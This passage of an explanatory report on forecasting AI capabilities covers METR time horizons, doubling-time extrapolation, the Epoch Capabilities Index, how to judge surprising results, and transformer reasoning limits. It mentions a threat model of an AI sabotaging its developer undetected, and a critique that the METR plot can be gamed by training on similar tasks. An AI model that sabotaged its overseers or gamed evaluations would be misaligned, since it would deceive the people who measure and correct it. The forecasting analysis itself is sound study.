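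Errors in those lengths matter more for the horizons than for the doubling time. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, so the trend line moves up by one doubling but keeps the same slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error as large as the typical difference between people's speeds could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

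By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published its next revision on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision added more open-ended work and tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives recent models such as OpenAI's Astra a horizon of about a working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

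The November doubling time is about 110 days, between version 1.1's figures of 131 and 89 days. METR's original figure was seven months, but Newsroom America describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, which is close to version 1.1's trend since 2023. A reader who doesn't know which years each figure covers could compare the November figure with four months and see a steady trend, or compare it with seven months and see one that has nearly doubled in speed.

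### Five doublings to a working month

Extrapolation itself takes one line of arithmetic. To find when the horizon will reach some target H, divide H by today's horizon h, count the doublings, and multiply by the doubling time D:

waiting time = D × log₂(H / h)

Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 31 times as long, or almost exactly five doublings. The dates below are counted from the model's release in late November 2025.

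| Years used for the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for a working month | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years | February 2027 |

The three forecasts use the same test and the same starting model, but they differ by almost a year and a half. The whole difference comes from the fitting window, the years of data used to fit the trend line. An error in Opus 4.5's estimated horizon would matter less. If the true horizon were twice the estimate, the forecast date would be earlier by one doubling time, or between three and six and a half months.

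A single new model also has little effect on the slope of a long trend. Suppose twelve models, spaced evenly over three years, lie exactly on a line with a doubling time of 131 days. If the newest model had twice the horizon the line implied, refitting would shorten the doubling time only to 125 days. With five models spaced evenly over one year, the same change would shorten it to 102 days. So a forecaster who fits the trend to a short window will revise it much more when a new release departs from it.

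It isn't obvious whether to fit the trend to a long or a short window of releases. A long window includes more models, but many of them were trained with methods that companies have since changed. A short window reflects current methods but includes few models. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for its trend since 2024.

Estimates from short windows have differed considerably within months. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but had not made the jump he had thought possible, which would have brought eight-hour horizons by then. Five months later, using several more models and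 the new tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the whole period since 2024.

Other forecasters have compromised between the long-run trend and faster recent ones. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because it was unclear whether the doubling time had recently shortened, as she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Continuing the 131-day trend would have given about 45 hours, and the 89-day trend about 120.

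The November results offer a check on the three doubling times. Astra came out about nine months after Opus 4.5. Starting from 5.3 hours, the doubling times imply horizons of about 15, 24 and 48 hours by then. A working week is 40 hours, so the two shorter windows did better, and the shortest came closest. The check is only rough because METR had changed the tasks in between, but it is still evidence against keeping the seven-month figure on the grounds that it had the most data behind it.

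### Scoring models and benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, needs no human timings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, computes it from ordinary benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which borrows from the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

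score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α is high if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α together by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take. For example, if a third model took both tests, its scores show how much harder one test was than the other.

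The formula also shows why raw scores are poorly suited to measuring a trend. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a capability gain of 0.55 units raises a model's score from 50% to 75%, but the same gain raises a score of 90% only to 96%. Someone watching the benchmark would mistake this saturation for a slowdown in progress.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI's index stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

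The method doesn't use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in nearly a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the line to about 4.4 units by October 2028, but warned that it does not account for what drives the trend.

They also checked the index against METR's horizons. Capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85, so it accounted for 85% of the variation among held-out models. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. By their conversion, 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which corresponds to a doubling time of about four months, close to version 1.1's trend since 2023. The agreement is some evidence that METR's trend doesn't depend entirely on its choice of tasks, though many of the benchmarks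 in the index also test coding and mathematics.

The weak point of the method is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires understanding images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. A general score could badly mislead someone forecasting one particular danger if a company had trained its model hard in that area, or had avoided it. The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet and the fit has little information to use.

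Epoch AI has since introduced a Bayesian version of the ECI with better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The trend has also moved. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above even the trend that reasoning models had followed before Astra.

### Exponential or faster

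An exponential trend has a constant doubling time, but some forecasters expect the doubling time to shrink. One argument is that a system able to do any task a human can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Another is that AI may speed up the research that produces better AI.

The difference is small for near milestones and very large for distant ones. Suppose the doubling time starts at 131 days and each doubling takes 10% or 20% less time than the one before. Adding up the intervals gives these waiting times from a horizon of 5.3 hours.

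| Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings (a working month) | 1.8 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 doublings (almost three working years) | 3.6 years | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Unlimited horizon | Never | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |

The last row is finite because the intervals form a geometric series. If the first interval is D and each one is a fraction r shorter than the one before, infinitely many of them add up to D/r. Such a curve therefore reaches an unlimited horizon on a definite date. That date depends heavily on r, which is hard to estimate precisely from a few years of data.

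In METR's original paper, an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR rejected a logistic curve, which would level off, because the data showed no slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The trend therefore can't be used to predict when progress will slow, though this doesn't make a slowdown unlikely.

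Another year of data changed the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures, using data from about 2022 or 2023 onward for the longer series. To mimic forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, checked its predictions for the following six months, added another model, and repeated this until the data ran out. A curve that only fits the old data well does badly in this test.

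On three measures (ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and a combined mathematics score), a pair of straight lines fit best. One line was for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and the other was for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Since a straight line through the logarithm is an exponential, METR's horizon had grown faster than a single exponential could describe.

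Two straight lines and a smoothly accelerating curve can look much alike so far, and Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted about equally well on any one measure. But the two shapes imply very different futures. If reasoning models brought a single change of pace, the doubling time should now be short but steady. It could even lengthen again, because a company can increase spending on a new training method tenfold only while that method is a small part of its budget. If AI progress is speeding up further progress, the doubling time should keep shrinking. A forecaster can't tell which of these is happening from the curves alone, and so needs evidence about the cause.

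The fourth measure, built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on that kind of work. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate lean toward coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training is easiest.

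More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If a company spreads one improvement across three releases, a fit that counts every release gives that period three times the weight. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with the best available score for each day, and its main conclusions held.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a deeper objection to the whole dispute, arguing that capability has no natural unit that stands for the same amount at every point on the scale, as a degree Celsius does. The same models improve roughly linearly on ECI and exponentially when measured by time horizon in hours, and neither scale is the true one. "Capability is growing exponentially" therefore has no clear meaning until someone names the measure. A forecast that the time horizon will pass 167 hours by a certain date is still clear and can turn out right or wrong.

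*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found this kind of distortion in METR's data. It reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI, and difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

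The best models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023, at under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, at about an hour. Some of the growth in horizons over those two years was therefore probably easier to achieve than the figures suggest. This makes the later growth, from one hour to many, look more impressive and, if anything, strengthens the case that progress has sped up.

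### What horizon would be dangerous?

The trend gives a date for danger only once the forecaster chooses H, the horizon at which a model becomes dangerous. Companies don't define their thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattack in hours or ECI points, so someone has to judge, for example, whether a model that can do a month of software work could also run a major cyberattack. That judgment can affect the date as much as the trend does. Raising H tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, which delays the forecast date by about a year if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and by almost two years if it doubles every seven months.

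The relevant success rate also depends on the threat. Attackers can often retry, so even the 50% horizon could understate the danger. But a system trying to sabotage its developer undetected might need to succeed almost every time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people graded the whole result instead of running a test. Horizons in other fields showed similar exponential growth but from different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

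Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap using data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied, so the delay could be longer.

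These comparisons rely on horizons inferred from a general index, ECI. In his article, Naam responds to critics who say that ECI may be the wrong measure and that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. The gap also matters more for automating a company's research, which involves a lot of messy work, than for finding software flaws. Finding a flaw is closer to METR's clean tasks because the attacker can check at once whether the exploit works.

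Anthropic's threshold for AI research partly avoids the problem because one of its tests is whether the pace of progress has doubled. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the baseline is the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. A forecaster can look for the doubling in the slope of a trend without deciding what any particular score means, but can't tell from the slope what caused it.

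Forecasts of even a clearly described milestone can differ by more than a year, depending on what the forecaster extrapolates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, which they call the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. Extending recent growth in the models' research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027. An exponential fitted to employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. A fuller simulation, in which automation speeds up later progress, gave a median of February 2027 when matched to METR's estimate of the current acceleration.

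## When does one surprising result show that the trend has changed?

In February 2026, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at a time horizon of about 14.5 hours. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 5.3 hours, two and a half months before Opus 4.6. If time horizons doubled every 131 days, Opus 4.6 should have reached about eight hours. Many people took the higher-than-expected result as a sign that AI progress had sped up. Six months earlier, a low result for GPT-5 had persuaded many that very fast progress was unlikely. METR has since revised its figures for both GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

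A result can miss the trend line because the measurement is wrong. The measurement can also be right but the model unusual, much better or worse at the tested tasks than its general ability would suggest. Or the trend may have changed, in which case later models will miss the old line too. These explanations can be impossible to tell apart when the result first appears, but each gives us reason to expect different later evidence.

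| Explanation | Same model, measured again | Same model on other kinds of test | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Moves back toward the line | Close to the trend | On the old line |
| Unusual model | Stays off the line | Close to the trend | Mostly on the old line |
| Changed trend | Stays off the line | Often off the trend too | Off the old line, from several developers |

### Telling the explanations apart

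Repeat measurements show how large the errors can be. When METR switched to new testing software in January 2026, it reran some models on the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. The models and tasks were the same, so the differences came from the software and from chance.

Estimates of how long tasks take humans add more error. In a March note on its modeling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR also ignores attempts by people who gave up, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

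Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of an unusual model. METR measured its time horizon at 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for o3. In a LessWrong discussion started by tdko, one commenter called Gemini a new favorite for general use, while another noted that it also scored modestly on SWE-bench, a separate coding test. Because the two coding tests agree, the weakness was probably real. But it was limited to one kind of work, and a forecaster would have been wrong to read it as a general slowdown in AI.

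A changed trend takes longer to confirm, because a faster pace shows up gradually. Suppose the doubling time drops from 131 days to 89. Six months later, new models will be only 0.66 doublings above the old line, or about 58% higher. METR's January note on the limits of time horizons (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, which is a standard deviation of roughly half a doubling. With an error that large, one model isn't enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.66 doublings. After a year the gap is 1.3 doublings and much easier to see. It also takes time to tell a faster pace from a one-off jump, since the difference is whether later models keep pulling further above the old line or stay the same distance above it.

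### Weighing the measurement against the trend

The more precise a surprising result is compared with the trend, the more it should move an estimate. For example, after correcting a mistake, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

The calculation works in doublings because time horizons grow by multiplication. From 5.3 to 66 hours is 3.64 doublings. A 95% interval normally covers about 3.92 standard deviations, so the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings. Suppose the trend predicts eight hours with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Each number then gets a weight in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

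weight on the measurement = (1/0.93²) / (1/0.93² + 1/0.5²) ≈ 0.22

Twelve hours is 0.58 doublings above eight hours. Moving 22% of that distance adds 0.13 doublings, so the best estimate is about 8.8 hours. If the whole trend line moved up by that much, forecast dates would come forward by about two and a half weeks. Taking the 12 hours at face value would bring them forward by 11 weeks.

A more precise measurement would deserve far more weight. If the interval had been 9 to 16 hours, the weight would have been 0.85 and the best estimate 11.3 hours.

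This calculation is approximate, partly because the interval extends 1.2 doublings below 12 hours but 2.5 above. The lower side arguably matters more here because the trend's prediction is below the measurement. Using only the lower side's width gives a weight of 0.41 and an estimate of 9.4 hours. Someone less sure of the trend, with a standard deviation of one doubling, would estimate about 10 hours.

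The measurement was also weak evidence about whether the trend had changed. Even if a faster trend had predicted exactly 12 hours, with the same half-doubling uncertainty, the result would be only 1.17 times as probable on that trend as on the old one. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who had given the faster trend a 30% chance should have raised that to 33%.

### GPT-5 looked slower than it was

In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval of roughly one to four and a half hours. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 25 minutes. A curve accompanying *AI 2027*, a scenario published that year in which AI progress speeds up sharply, showed the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. tdko called the 25-minute result strong evidence against the scenario.

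Lifland, who worked on the forecasts for *AI 2027*, agreed that progress seemed slower than in the scenario. But he replied that the curve was a simplified version of the underlying model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's path to superhuman coding in March 2027.

tdko was right about the curve. METR's later figures imply that even Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. But GPT-5's first measurement also made the overall pace look slower than it was. In January 2026, METR measured the model again with its revised tasks and got 214 minutes, 55% more than before. Each estimate lies inside the other's 95% interval, so the revision was no larger than METR had warned it could be.

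A forecaster could have estimated the pace from OpenAI's two leading models of 2025, o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. The figures in the table come from METR, and the rest of the example follows from them.

| | First measurements | January 2026 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Implied doubling time | 204 days | 137 days |
| Implied date for a working month | January 2029 | September 2027 |

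The first measurements seemed to confirm the old seven-month doubling time. Extrapolating them to late November 2025 gives a horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes, while extrapolating the later measurements gives about 6 hours 10 minutes. Opus 4.5, released that month, had a measured horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised tasks. Two models are far too few to establish a trend.

The same discussion continued in the fall, when METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes, below GPT-5's. One commenter took this as support for a prediction that growth would level off, but admitted it was only one data point. Another replied that Sonnet 4.5 should be compared with the previous Sonnet, at 1 hour 8 minutes, because Anthropic also makes larger models. Eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic released one of those larger models, Opus 4.5, which METR first estimated at 4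 hours 49 minutes.

Mixing versions of the test can reverse the ranking of models. In November 2025, METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged it an on-trend improvement. Comparing that first figure with GPT-5's revised 3 hours 34 minutes makes the newer model look worse.

### Opus 4.6 looked faster than it was

METR revised its first estimate for Opus 4.6 less than two weeks after publishing it. On March 3, it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made every model's success curve too shallow, which inflated the horizons of strong models. The estimate fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes.

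METR then analyzed the same model's results in other reasonable ways. The table gives the horizon, in hours, from each analysis. The figure for a shared slope follows from METR's noise-adjusted result and the size of the adjustment.

| Analysis | Horizon |
|---|---|
| First published estimate | 14.5 |
| After correcting the mistake | 12.0 |
| Same slope for every model's curve | About 8.4 |
| Adjusted for noise in the task lengths | 7.6 |
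| Private tasks only | 7.2 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 |

METR warns against relying too heavily on the noise adjustments, which are very uncertain. The shared-slope version is better supported, since it best predicted results on tasks that METR had left out of the fit. Fithian later found that it beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Its estimate of 8.4 hours is close to the eight hours that the trend implied, though the method would also shift other models' horizons somewhat.

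Better results on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model sometimes failed very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain that end of the curve.

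Opus 4.6 may also have been an unusual model. The drop to 7.2 hours on private tasks came almost entirely from excluding a few machine-learning research tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorized them, and noted that Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimization tasks. The high scores probably reflected real ability, but a few tasks at which one model excels can add hours to its horizon.

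A forecaster who accepted both first estimates, 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 on the revised tasks and 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, would have calculated a doubling time of about seven weeks. At that pace, the figure would have reached about 240 hours, or six working weeks, by the time OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. Astra's estimate in the November reports was about one working week, or 40 hours. Starting from the weighted estimate of 8.8 hours and keeping the 131-day doubling time gives 27 hours, which is too low but much closer. The change of tasks makes this check rough too.

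Cotra, who works at METR, looked at the individual tasks rather than taking the 12 hours literally. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. This was good evidence of ability on long tasks, regardless of the curve fitted to the results, and it led her to raise her forecast for the end of the year. It couldn't show how far the model's ability extended beyond those tasks.

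### Why surprises are hard to see near the top of a test

Saturation also hides differences between individual models. Two imaginary models with horizons of 40 and 160 hours, and the same slope as in the earlier example, 0.6, would succeed on 69% and 88% of 16-hour tasks, respectively. On ten such tasks, the fourfold difference in horizon would produce about two extra successes, which could easily be chance.

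This may make a real leap look like a modest improvement, or a couple of lucky successes look like a leap. When METR added longer tasks in January 2026, the upper end of its interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The improvement lasted only until May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and issued its 16-hour warning.

A benchmark with few tasks in the relevant range can have the same problem well before it is saturated. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could improve its model's result by training on similar work, even unintentionally. The critique also argues that horizons may add little information beyond a plain success rate.

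### Which results get attention

METR doesn't measure every model. In spring 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon, and warned readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It gives priority to models that it needs to assess for risks from autonomous AI. A gap in the chart may therefore mean that METR lacked time to measure new models rather than that progress stopped.

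Striking results usually spread furthest. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the mood after February's results had gone "from feverish to panicked". According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6's score did a lot to create an impression of acceleration. The newsletter also quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

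Record results are also likely to be too high, even if each measurement is unbiased. Suppose five models all have a true horizon of eight hours, and each measurement has METR's usual error of about a factor of two. The highest measurement will typically be about 12 hours, so anyone who follows only the record holder will see a false 50% improvement. In practice the effect is probably smaller, because METR gives the models the same tasks and some of the errors are correlated.

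A surprising result is weaker evidence that the trend has changed if the forecaster found it by searching a chart for outliers. Suppose each new model independently has a 5% chance of landing outside the expected range if the trend hasn't changed, and a 50% chance if it has. If a forecaster picked one model in advance and it lands outside, the likelihood ratio in favor of a change is 10. But with twelve models, the chance that at least one lands outside is 46% even if the trend hasn't changed. If the forecaster searched all twelve for an outlier, finding one gives a ratio of at most 1/0.46, or about 2.2.

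Choosing which models to include gives a forecaster more ways to find a break. In November 2026, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew a METR chart that scored Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased, on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The post included versions with no trend lines, with only public models, and with only Opus models. In dprkay's fit, capability jumped with the larger Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump followed by faster growth fit the data quite well.

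### A test for a changed trend

A forecaster can reasonably conclude that the trend has changed when several models from different developers depart from the old trend line in the same direction, more than one kind of measure shows the shift, and there is a cause that would explain it. Using several models reduces the effect of chance, and including different developers makes it less likely that the shift reflects one company's training choices. But if the tasks are faulty, the results for ten models can all be wrong in the same way, and only a different kind of measure will reveal that.

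Knowing the cause of a change helps forecasters predict where it should appear and whether it should last. If training models to reason step by step sped up progress, the gains should be largest in coding and mathematics, which is roughly the pattern Epoch AI found.

In February 2026, the case that Opus 4.6 marked a new trend rested mainly on one model from one developer and one test. By November, the evidence for a pace faster than METR's original seven-month doubling was much stronger. It included models from several developers, the Epoch Capabilities Index as well as time horizons, and a plausible cause in reasoning models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR also found capabilities at Anthropic advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own help with research was probably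 responsible for most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.)

That last finding is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The case is also weaker for everyday work than for benchmarks, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trends implied.

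Forecasters can avoid arguing over the test afterward by writing down a rule before the next releases. One possible rule is that the next three leading models, from at least two developers, must all be more than half a doubling above the old trend line. If the old trend still held and errors were independent with a standard deviation of half a doubling, this would happen 0.4% of the time. If the doubling time had dropped from 131 days to 89 and all three models came out about six months after the drop, it would happen 24% of the time, making it about 60 times as likely as under the old trend.

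The rule would still miss three-quarters of such changes at six months, though it would catch about 85% of them after a year. A forecaster who needs safeguards ready early can't wait that long. In the meantime, they should use each new model's likelihood ratio to update the probability of a faster trend, even if it only rises from 30% to 33%.

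## What do limits on reasoning say about future danger?

A paper reporting that AI models cannot do something could move the forecast date of dangerous AI back by years or not at all, depending on where the limit comes from. Some limits are theorems about a neural network design, and they hold for every model of that design, however its developer trains it. Others are measured in particular models under particular conditions, and may not apply to next year's models. Many limits disappear once a model is allowed to write out its reasoning or use tools such as a programming language, as models doing real work usually are.

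### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Leading language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network that reads and writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). To choose each new token, the model passes the text through a fixed stack of layers, each working from the results of the layer below. A longer text gives every layer more to process but doesn't add layers. A model with 100 layers can therefore do only about 100 rounds of work in sequence before it writes a token. That token then becomes part of the input, and the stack runs again from the bottom.

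Suppose a model reads a list of instructions for rearranging five cards and has to give their final order. Each step is easy if the model can write down the order after every instruction. But if it has to answer at once, it must process the whole list in a single pass through its layers, and any fixed number of layers will be too few for a long enough list.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how far written steps raise this limit, which depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n.

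| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to n | Any problem that means updating one of a fixed number of states at each step, such as the order of the cards |
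| Polynomial in n (n², n³ and so on) | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Some of these limits depend on standard but unproved conjectures in complexity theory, and the abilities in the last two rows require a small change to the usual transformer design. The table covers only what some transformer could do with ideal weights. Training may never find those weights, and the polynomial number of steps may take far too much compute to run.

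*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on existing models. If a model's chain of thought is replaced with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as meaningless filler, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the best that any fixed-depth circuit achieves on the task. Training cannot raise this ceiling. For a problem equivalent to the card example, with 60 possible rearrangements, the ceiling approaches the 1-in-60 chance of guessing as the list grows.

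This limit is less strict than it sounds for lists of ordinary length. A model could combine all neighboring pairs of rearrangements at once, reducing 128 to 64, then 32, and so on, reaching one after seven rounds. A million would take 20 rounds. A model with 100 layers may therefore have enough depth for any list it is likely to be given, if training teaches it this method. He and colleagues tested small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 items. With a chain of thought, the models solved lists of every length. Without one, their accuracy fell to the ceiling as the lists grew, though models with more layers handled longer lists before the drop.

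He and colleagues also erased the chains of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling a chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. Nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, so these results only measure how much these particular models rely on their chains. A larger model, or one with more practice at answering directly, might lose less.

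### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), the best-known recent claim that reasoning models had hit a barrier. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. The most familiar is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river under restrictions, and restacking blocks.

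The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Apple team took 25 samples per model at each level of difficulty and checked every move with a simulator. On easy versions, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed at around eight, which take 255. Near the size at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

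Two further results suggested a deeper failure. When the prompt included the algorithm for solving the puzzle, so that the model only had to carry it out, performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle, but went wrong after about four in a river crossing that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few examples of larger river crossings because these are rare on the web.

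Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Anthropic's model Claude Opus largely wrote, and blamed the design of the tests. River crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving them. Long Hanoi solutions can also exceed the 64,000 tokens the models were allowed. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within that limit at 41,000 tokens, but a 13-disk solution takes 82,000.

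The revised Apple paper dropped the largest river crossings and Hanoi puzzles, but its main finding still holds. Solving an eight-disk Hanoi puzzle takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen, after correcting an earlier calculation, agreed that the models failed well before reaching their token limits. He argued that they chose to stop early, since one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but in eight-disk puzzles the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40, which is a mistake rather than a choice to stop. The models also failed river crossings with three pairs, which are solvable.

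Lawsen got his more important result when he asked models to write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost always got it right, although he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. That is a fair point about reasoning, but a forecast of danger depends on what a model can accomplish, and a model that can write and run a program doesn't need to list the moves itself.

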